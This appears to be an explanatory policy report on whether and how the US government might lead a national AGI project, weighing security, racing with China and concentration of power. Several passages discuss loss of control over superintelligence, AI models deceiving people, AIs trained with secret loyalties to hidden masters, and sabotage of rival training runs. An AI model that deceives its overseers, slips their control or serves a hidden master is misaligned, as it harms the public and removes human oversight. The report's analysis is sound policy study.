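# A Government-Led National Project to Build AGI: What Would Make It Politically Sustainable and Bipartisan

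## What is a government-led AGI project?

A government-led AGI project, or national AGI project, is a programme in which a government directs the building of artificial general intelligence, whoever owns the companies and computers involved. The United States has no such programme, but since 2024 a congressional commission has recommended one, a former OpenAI researcher has predicted one, and OpenAI's chief executive has wondered aloud whether one might have been better than companies like his own. Most people who discuss the idea compare it to the Manhattan Project, through which the US government built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The comparison is not very informative, because some people use it to mean large contracts with private firms and others to mean a single guarded site where the state trains the most advanced models itself.

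### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary. Fortune (2025) defines it as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, without specifying how much of human intelligence counts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is stricter, requiring AI to equal or outperform people in all cognitive areas. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, but the Trump administration uses the term much more loosely, for AI in general. In October 2026, the Department of Energy described a batch of research grants as work on "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). This use of the term does not imply that the department has AI more capable than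 its scientists.

A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. People in the field call these companies laboratories, but they are different from the national laboratories, the Department of Energy's research centres, which also appear in this report.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That is a ten-thousandfold increase, and Belfield thinks another of the same size is possible by 2030. Training a frontier model therefore requires a very large building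 full of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city uses. Belfield concluded that by 2024 this had already shut out universities, open-source groups and ordinary start-ups. Outside China, that left Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, and the AI companies that had deals to use their computers.

Private companies now build the most capable models and decide what to build and when. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this is odd compared with nuclear weapons or space exploration, where the state was involved from early on. Development is also concentrated, so a government that wanted to take charge would have to deal with perhaps half a dozen firms and a handful of chip suppliers, which is far more manageable than taking charge of an industry such as software.

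### How the idea reached Washington

People in Silicon Valley talked about a government AGI project for years before officials did. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might set up and secure one, says the idea entered the mainstream in June 2024. That month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who has since launched an AI investment fund, published the 165-page monograph *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* online.

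In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecast that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". In his scenario, models improve by visible leaps and AI revenue at the big technology companies passes $100 billion a year. Then an incident frightens people, such as a model helping a novice make a bioweapon, a model hacking a critical system by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a leading laboratory. Around 2026 or 2027, officials start to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and soon afterwards a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location. He expected the politics to resemble March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from near-indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of national output.

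Aschenbrenner insists that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive". This is only half convincing, since he titles one part of the chapter "Why The Project is the only way" and argues that if the project is bound to come, sooner is better. Still, the chapter is mostly a forecast, and if fear will lead Washington to back the project, no one needs to build a coalition for it. He says that the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration" and adds only a footnote on the politics. There he recalls that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, advises against repeating this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

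Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecast claim by claim on his personal site. He judged that, by 21 May 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure predictions had proved correct, gained supporting evidence or were on track. Most of the political prescriptions had gone unfulfilled, or events had moved the other way. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. (That 1950 act lets a president require companies to put government orders first and to allocate materials for national defence.) Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or beyond. Still, it suggests that more capable AI does not by itself lead to a government project.

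Five months after the essay, the idea gained official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ...". All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

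The Commission defined AGI inconsistently. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase matches how most people use the term, but the second is closer to superintelligence, since it requires a system to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. Congress would therefore have had trouble knowing when the program had finished.

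The Commission's proposed methods were much more conventional than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. It asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. It also asked that the Secretary of Defense give AI-related items a "DX rating", the highest priority the government can attach to an order with a supplier. It did not propose taking over any company, and its recommendation gave no cost figure.

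Some critics accepted the Commission's goal but disputed its use of the Manhattan Project as a model. Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat now at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, replied to the Commission in the online journal Lawfare. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued that a secret, centralised military effort would feed public suspicion of AI, and that the moon landings were a better model. Their proposal is included below among the forms a project could take.

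### The Genesis Mission

A year after the Commission's report, the government started a different project. On 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025) ordered a national effort to speed up scientific research with AI. Genesis is not the AGI project, though some people have assumed it is because officials compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo (McKenzie, 2025).

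The Genesis Mission aims to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a ..." (Department of Energy, 2025). Its main component, under the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), is an "American Science and Security Platform" that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data. Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries out the mission, while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has what the order calls "general leadership". The six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics (Tech Policy Press).

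The department showed the platform in a recorded video at a summit in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes how it is meant to work. A researcher signs in once with credentials from their home institution and chooses among frontier models through a "Model Access Gateway." From the same place, they can use laboratory datasets and simulation programs and connect their own tools. That month the department also announced 278 team awards to groups from 342 institutions. It had set aside $293 million for the teams, and the largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. The department's own release, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), stresses that applications came from all 50 states. By October, the first year's total was 297 projects.

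The Energy Department's Genesis Mission gives scientists a gateway to frontier models that companies have built, but it is not an effort to build their successor. In February 2026 the department named Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among its partners. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that the hoped-for speed-up in research depends on the big companies' AI supercomputers. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Mission, has complained that coverage focuses too much on the AI. "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering," he said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

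The Genesis awards are also small compared with spending on past national projects. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. The $293 million for the Genesis teams, which is only part of the Mission's budget, is about 0.3 percent of that.

The line between the Mission and an AGI project could blur. According to Converge Digest, the order calls for a platform that can train foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses) and run AI agents with some autonomy. Gil talks of systems that would carry out the whole scientific method, from hypothesis to analysis. An AI that could do this in every field would be hard to distinguish from AGI. For now, though, the Mission aims to solve a list of scientific problems, whereas an AGI project would aim to build a general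 machine. The Mission also leaves the frontier laboratories alone. It is already more contentious than its purpose might suggest. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil was pushing back in November 2026 on reports that his office had diverted other research funds to the Mission.

### Talk of ownership in 2026

While Genesis got going, the argument about the frontier companies turned to who should own and control them. In early 2026 the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over the terms of military contracts. *Sam Altman wonders*, by Cassel, relays an account from Fortune's AI editor that officials suggested they might use the Defense Production Act to make the company accept the government's terms. The editor called this a kind of "soft nationalization", in which the state directs a private company through contracts, orders or conditions without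 taking ownership, as it would in full nationalisation.

At about the same time, according to the news site Coinlive, a member of the public asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what would happen if the government tried to nationalise the company. Altman replied that he had thought for a long time that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". This was not quite an endorsement, though people have quoted it as one. He said that he could not predict what the government would do and that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current path, and he called for a close partnership between governments and the companies. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* sets his remark beside a blunter one from the head of Palantir, a defence software company, who warned that an industry that takes away white-collar jobs and spurns the military should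 expect nationalisation.

By June, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take equity in AI companies, and Trump was considering public stakes as well. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the senator's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), arguing that the state should step in if investors lose faith in the two companies, and that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of profit.

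A public stake in an AI company differs from a national AGI project. A government could own a tenth of OpenAI and collect dividends with no say over what the company trains. It could also control all of the company's decisions without owning any shares.

### Six forms, from least to most state control

The table compares the proposals by who owns the companies and computers, who pays, who is in command, and what happens to developers outside the project. It orders the forms of project by how much the government would direct the building of frontier models. Where a proposal leaves a question open, the table gives the most natural reading of it.

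| Form | Who owns | Who pays | Who commands | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science platform, as in the Genesis Mission | The state owns the national laboratories' assets; companies own their models | Federal government, with private partners | Energy Secretary, for the platform only | Carry on, and supply the platform |
| Apollo-style programme, from Chessen and Martell | Many companies, universities and agencies | Federal government | A civilian federal programme that sets goals and hands out funds | Carry on; some receive grants |
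| Joint venture or defence contract, from *The Project* | Private shareholders | Congress, with the companies | National security agencies | Leading laboratories merge into the effort |
| Allied public-private partnership, from Belfield | Companies stay private; the partners buy the computing cluster jointly | United States, allies, companies and investors | US government, after consulting the others | Join, or fall behind for want of the newest chips |
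| One centralised project, from Hastings-Woodhouse | Companies may stay private on paper | Federal government | Executive branch, with a board that can block decisions | Cannot get the compute for frontier training |
| Nationalisation, from Schneier and Sanders | The state | Federal government, if it buys the companies at market price | The state | Depends on how many companies the state takes |

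It is debatable whether an Apollo-style programme counts as a national AGI project, because the government would spend heavily but leave companies to build the frontier models. Chessen and Martell want the government to fund AI education, help for small businesses, research into technical approaches that companies neglect, safety and security work, a national store of data, and a great deal of new electricity. They compare part of this to the agricultural extension offices that once taught farmers new methods. They argue that AGI would resemble electricity more than a bomb, so a country would gain most by spreading it widely, and being first to build it would not be enough. This is the mildest proposal for industry, although at Apollo's scale it would be far from the cheapest for taxpayers.

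In a joint venture, the government starts to take command. Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and doubted that researchers would become military employees, though he did not rule it out. Cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government would form a venture that was "functionally a project of the national security state". The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Military uses would stay with the government. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner. He noted that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a technology he ranked with weapons of mass destruction, since companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

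The Commission's plan is near the less interventionist end of this range. The government would sign the contracts and set the priorities, but the plan does not call for the laboratories to merge.

Belfield's design includes other countries and is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads that programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies buy into one of three tiers. A country's tier determines how much technology it receives, which subcontracts it can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. Belfield prefers this model to the popular idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory where many states share the cost of machines that none could easily afford alone, because AI has many military uses and particle physics has few. He excludes China for the same reason. He admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

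Belfield's partnership would grow in stages. The United States and allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would first agree on a pilot and commit in advance to buy the next generation of chips. They would build one cluster, probably in the United States and under American security, and train a frontier model on it. If this went well, they would pay for a bigger cluster and a bigger model, deciding again every year or two. They would bring in the remaining private projects only later. Belfield would not ban anyone from training a large model, but chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Other buyers could get those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. A company that stayed out could still train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models.

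Allies would be consulted but would not have a vote. Belfield considers joint decisions by consensus or majority and expects Washington to reject both, because it could be blocked or outvoted. The partners' freedom to leave would still restrain Washington, especially since the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Drawing on nuclear power, he suggests that members could use the finished model remotely, or that licensed bodies in each country could receive a copy under supervision, much as power stations receive uranium from a central enrichment plant.

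Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate. The feasibility ranking is the most relevant to political support, and nothing Dubach found in 2026 would raise it.

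A centralised project would leave AI companies no choice about taking part. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no view on whether the government should attempt one and asks only how to make it less dangerous. She suggests that the president could act without nationalising the companies, by using the Defense Production Act to compel them to accept contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the project took all the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, which would amount to a ban on private development without legislation. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would hold up legally, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

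Her design is meant to keep bad news from being held up inside the project. Technical teams would report on a fixed schedule, and also whenever they scaled up compute by a set amount or a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff could dissent through a protected channel, and both they and the leadership could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to approve each new training run. This is the only one of the six forms whose author has drawn up an organisation chart, which suggests that planning for the other five is thin.

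Nationalisation gives the government the most ownership of any option in the table, but it does not necessarily make the government the only developer. If the state bought only OpenAI and Anthropic, it would still compete with Google and Meta. Belfield thinks large-scale nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, seizing them without payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition, and the US government has had little practice in running nationalised companies for decades. Schneier and Sanders avoid part of the price problem because their proposal applies only if the companies' valuations collapse.

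Some plans would combine several of these forms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation, a separate state-run project and a public-private partnership as possible starting points, and leaves open whether one national effort might include several AI projects. A project could also begin as a partnership and come under tighter government control later. This complicates any promise made to win votes at the start, because a senator who supports contracts with five competing firms may be voting for the first stage of a project that will later have no competitors.

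### Two tests of political support

In the rest of this report, "bipartisan" means that a substantial share of the elected members of both the Republican and the Democratic parties back the project. Support from a few defectors in one party is not enough. Strictly speaking, the China commission's unanimous vote does not qualify either, because the commissioners were not elected and Congress did not act on their advice.

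"Politically sustainable" means the project can keep its funding, legal authority and the public's consent through a change of president, a change of majority in Congress, and a serious failure.

Sustainability is harder to achieve than bipartisanship, mainly because a project has to keep its support over time. Congress could meet the bipartisan standard in one afternoon, perhaps out of the fear Aschenbrenner predicts, and lose interest by the next budget. An appropriation, the act of Congress that lets an agency spend money, usually lasts one year. An executive order can disappear even faster. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to notify the government of their training plans and share their safety results. Hastings-Woodhouse describes this as the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier development. Trump revoked it within days of returning to office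 in January 2025. The Genesis Mission also began with an executive order.

Even if a project started in 2027 and reached superintelligence by 2030, as Aschenbrenner imagined, it would need money from Congress three or four times. It would also pass to a new president in January 2029, during the most dangerous stretch of the work. Belfield expects a project to take years or decades, with a new and larger funding request every year or two, so several presidents and many Congresses would each have the chance to stop it.

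## Should a government lead the building of AGI?

Most of the argument over whether a government should lead the building of AGI is about superintelligence, because both sides tend to assume that AGI would take over AI research and soon produce something far more capable than itself. Supporters argue that only the state can protect the technology from spies and has a lawful chain of command for something so powerful. They also argue that companies have strong commercial reasons to rush, while a single project with a lead over China could slow down for safety. Opponents dispute these claims, and several think the project would cause the disasters its supporters fear.

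### The case for a government project

The case for a government-led project starts from a claim about military power. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expects the entire US arsenal to be obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, so he classes AGI with nuclear weapons rather than the internet. Anyone who expects AI to change things more slowly has less reason to accept the rest of his case. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent.

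If the military claim is right, espionage becomes a serious problem. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks no company could keep its weights safe if China's intelligence service made stealing them its top priority. The state could vet researchers and monitor them constantly, have them work in secure rooms, and guard the data centres. He says security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary.

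Much of the evidence for this comes from *America's Superintelligence Project*, which Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI published in April 2025. They spent 12 months on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a data centre worth about $2 billion, which housed AI clusters for a large cloud company, and brought former special forces operators to look for weak points. One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take six months to a year.

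Security at the laboratories sounded no better. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises about two flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights unnoticed. He said managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. Other researchers said that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading laboratories.

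Outsiders can check very little of this. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the Harrises blacked out many passages. The claim that China has penetrated every laboratory is an official's assessment. The public cases they cite, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, support only the claim that China steals from some laboratories. The Harrises also acknowledge that most laboratories had improved their security somewhat since 2024. One former OpenAI researcher disagreed with them about the cause of the problem, guessing that executives understand the threat but expect at most a light penalty for poor security, whereas if they fell behind they would lose their chance at AGI. If he is right, heavier penalties might solve much of the problem without a government project.

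Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) replies more generally that Washington could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. A single project would have more money for security and fewer systems to defend, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. The note reaches no conclusion on which effect would be larger. A project would also lose some of its staff to strict vetting. A senior researcher at one leading laboratory told the Harrises that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that many are Chinese nationals.

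Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence is a weapon comparable to nuclear arms, an elected government should control it, as it controls the army. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks the head of a private laboratory could otherwise overthrow the government, even without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. The Constitution, the courts and officers' readiness to refuse illegal orders have long restrained the state, but the laboratories' special governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

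The Harrises distrust some of the executives too, but they think a government project would have the same problem, because a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They looked to nuclear command for a model, and specialists told them that launch authority is delegated more than most people realise, since in some circumstances a base commander can authorise a launch. Nuclear command is also much simpler. An officer decides where to aim and whether to fire, while the operator of an AI model can type any instruction. The state therefore has experience controlling dangerous weapons, but it does not yet have a chain of command for superintelligence.

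The commercial argument is simpler. Laboratories are start-ups with investors and rivals, and Aschenbrenner expects competition to push them through the most dangerous stage of development at full speed. Many insiders told the Harrises that their laboratories' leaders would not act on signs that a model was deceiving people, especially under pressure to release it. The Harrises also complain that companies use control techniques mainly to protect their brands, for instance by stopping a model from saying controversial things. The Harrises want public money to fund research into controlling superintelligence because the market does not reward it.

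Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can recognise them. Forethought's researchers list these effects and add that teams within a single project might still race each other. A government project would answer to the National Security Council instead of investors, but it would also face pressure. The Harrises expect competition with China to push it to deploy systems quickly, possibly before anyone has worked out how to control them.

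The last argument is that a single project could use a lead over China to test its models. If the United States were a year ahead, the project could take six months to test a worrying model, whereas two companies a few weeks apart could not, because whichever one stopped would lose its place. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead. Forethought's researchers point out the odd consequence that if pooling all the computers sped up American AI progress, it could reduce the pressure to race, because the country could go more slowly later.

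This works only if the lead is real and the government is willing to use it to pause. The Harrises think the United States has no lead until it secures its laboratories, since China can steal whatever the laboratories discover. They want the government to disrupt China's progress and secure American research before speeding that research up. Forethought's researchers warn that China might respond to a merged American project by merging its own projects, in which case the American lead might not grow. They add that a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China could find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, even if it had time to spare.

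### The case against

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, responded to the China commission's recommendation the day after it appeared. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) calls an AGI race "a suicide race". He argues that a machine better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a machine or give it human goals, and a race would leave no time to find out, so everybody, including the winner, would lose control of it.

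Tegmark overstates how far experts agree. He writes that the leading ones accept that there is no way to control AGI, and he accuses the commission of "scientific fraud" for implying otherwise. But the joint warning he cites, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, was that AGI could cause human extinction. People can sign that without thinking control is impossible. His argument still works if control is only difficult and takes longer to work out than AGI takes to build, because hurrying would then make the danger worse.

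Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more careful case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept the assumptions of people who want to race and try to show that these lead to the opposite conclusion. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It would have to arrive in a sudden leap, because otherwise other states could keep up, and it would have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second assumption is that states act rationally, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

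The first danger they derive is war. If an American project could cancel out China's and Russia's nuclear deterrents, both countries would have good reason to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this, all with drawbacks. The rivals might not understand the stakes, but then there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, but data centres of that size are easy to see. Or the rivals might believe they could win, but then the race is close and leaves no time for safety. Espionage is also a problem, because the project gains no lead if China can steal the work, but blocking the theft gives China more reason to attack.

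The next danger Katzke and Futerman discuss is loss of control. They take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that the racers' own assumptions make it more likely and more harmful. An advance sudden enough to overwhelm other countries' armed forces would leave very little time to develop new methods of control, and a machine that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Even if a state avoided both war and loss of control, the few people in charge of the machine would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too, so an American race to save liberal democracy from China might end it in the United States.

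One answer is that racing may be tragic but unavoidable, since each side fears that the other will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman take this seriously, and imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. But they think that when both states understand the dangers, each would prefer that neither built it. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which a player wants to cheat only if it expects the other to cheat, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. The table gives Katzke and Futerman's illustrative scores for one state.

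| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, the pairs of numbers in the paper would reward the state that holds back alone, which contradicts its text. The scores here follow the text.)

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman believe that even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement, because each side would need only modest confidence in the other.

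The conclusion depends heavily on the table's score of zero for holding back while a rival races, which is only one point worse than the score when both race. People who want a national project think that being the only state without superintelligence would be a catastrophe. If that outcome scores −20 and everything else stays the same, a state needs to be about 72 percent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but inspections would have to be much better.

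It is uncertain whether they could be. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from similar civilian technology and when the technology is not widely used across the economy. Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general meets neither condition but that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. This was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because companies now use enormous data centres to train the models they sell, and an inspector would have to find out what a particular training run was for. They also concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less compute.

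*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by quietly corrupting training runs or, at the extreme, by attacking data centres. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this threat of sabotage "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes relations between the AI powers. The paper also argues that the threat could keep the peace if states made clear how they would escalate, built data centres far from cities and let others see what went on inside them.

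A national project would be an obvious target. The version that the Harrises propose would also conduct offensive operations from the start, which every experienced operator they consulted told them would be necessary. Their $20,000 attack supports both sides of the argument, because it shows both that American data centres need protection and how cheaply a rival could stop an American project. The Harrises reply that private laboratories run the same risk. They expect that China would steal the weights and wreck the equipment of any company that came close to superintelligence, whether or not the government was involved. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that leaving AGI to companies would keep the peace, but it does not address the objection of people who want nobody to build it.

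The threat of sabotage may also be less stable than its proponents hope. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, support deterrence up to a point, but think it would slow AI development without stopping it permanently. They also warn that it could lead to military escalation. If projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, they add, missiles would be the only threat left. Stronger security is the best argument for a national project, but it could therefore make an attack on the project more violent.

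Forethought's researchers worry more about concentration of power than about war. They give three reasons why merging the laboratories would concentrate power. There would be no rival companies with the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. The public would have worse access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. And the project would be closer to the government than several companies could be, if only because the president has limited time. The researchers worry in particular about secret loyalties, where somebody trains an AI to serve a hidden master, because a single project would have fewer independent experts around it to discover them.

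Forethought's researchers conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but they stress how unsure they are. They might be wrong if only one project could be made secure, if regulators failed to restrain several companies, or if China lacked the chips to respond. They hold most firmly that the effect of merging projects is very unclear, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run probably matters more than which one is chosen. The Harrises would reply that a Chinese superintelligence would answer to Xi Jinping alone, while an American project could at least have public oversight. This is true, but the researchers are comparing one American project with several American ones.

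### Regulating the companies, or building nothing

If several private projects are safer than one public project, the government could regulate them instead. Forethought's researchers suggest that companies could need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model, and that outsiders could inspect how the leading company trains and uses its AI. To stop that company from pulling too far ahead, the government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. The government could still fund and protect the companies through ordinary defence contracts.

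Aschenbrenner thinks regulation might be suitable if AI developed slowly. But he expects the situation to change every week during the year or so when AI is rapidly improving itself. Officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety results, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the previous model. He compares this to fighting a war, which few people would want to entrust to a licensing agency. Forethought's researchers admit that good regulation is difficult in such a young field.

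The two positions are closer in practice than they look. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists whom the Harrises consulted, including some in government, did not think the government would run such a project well from day to day. The Harrises therefore recommend a public-private partnership, in which officials supervise the project and closely watch security, control and the chain of command, while the companies do most of the technical work. A regulator with enough money and legal power would do many of the same things. The main differences are that a partnership would have a common goal and could merge the companies, while a regulator would leave them in competition.

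Other opponents want nobody to build superintelligence, and a bill discussed below has the same aim. Tegmark wants the United States to build what he calls "Tool AI", to strengthen industry, science, education, health care and defence without creating something the country cannot control. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement with China that covers only projects aimed at superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

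The Harrises report that no national security professional they spoke to took the idea of cooperating with China or Russia seriously. Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles for years, and China, according to their sources, refuses to discuss or acknowledge the growth of its nuclear arsenal. The Harrises would consider an agreement only if it did not depend on trust, for example if tamper-proof chips could report how their owners used them. In 2025 they thought such chips were years away. They still want the United States to be able to choose not to build superintelligence if nobody can control it, which would require good intelligence about China's progress.

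### Where the two sides part

The sides disagree about whether a race is unavoidable, and partly about whether it has started. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want Washington to avoid provoking it. The Harrises point to a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, and to reports that the AI company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. This evidence suggests that China considers AI extremely important, but not that it has a project to build superintelligence. An American project might persuade China to start one.

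They also disagree about the state, more over whether it can be trusted than over its competence. Few people on either side expect the government to be good at running a frontier laboratory. Aschenbrenner is not confident that it would be, and mainly argues that start-ups would be worse. He relies on constitutional limits because they have worked for so long, while Forethought's researchers doubt that a project would keep respecting them once it had become far more powerful than everyone else. No historical case can settle this, since no government has ever had a machine that could replace the officials and soldiers whose obedience it needs.

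The deepest disagreement is about whether anyone can make superintelligence safe in time. The Harrises asked 12 current or former laboratory researchers how likely people were to lose control of it, and the usual answers ranged from 10 to 80 percent. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals, below 10 percent. These estimates are opinions, and 12 people are too few to represent the field, but they help explain why people disagree about government leadership. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent will worry mostly about who gives the AI its orders, while someone who thinks it is 80 percent will care little whether a company or a government builds it.

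A better design could meet some of the objections. Officials who doubt they can run a laboratory could leave the technical work to the companies. To preserve public access to advanced AI, the project could let many companies adapt its models and sell them, as Forethought's researchers suggest. The safety features in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, such as a board that must approve each training run, would help counter the temptation to rush. Safeguards against the misuse of power, discussed below, could also help, but only if they still worked after the project had become powerful enough to ignore them.

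No design could remove a rival's reason to be afraid. Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide from China. The United States could promise to share the benefits and never to attack, but it would make that promise before it had superintelligence, and China would have to trust it to keep its word afterwards. If Tegmark is right that nobody will know how to control the machine in time, no way of organising the project would solve that problem either. At most, a good design could ensure that someone in the project has the authority to stop it.

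## What would the project cost, and what legal powers would it need?

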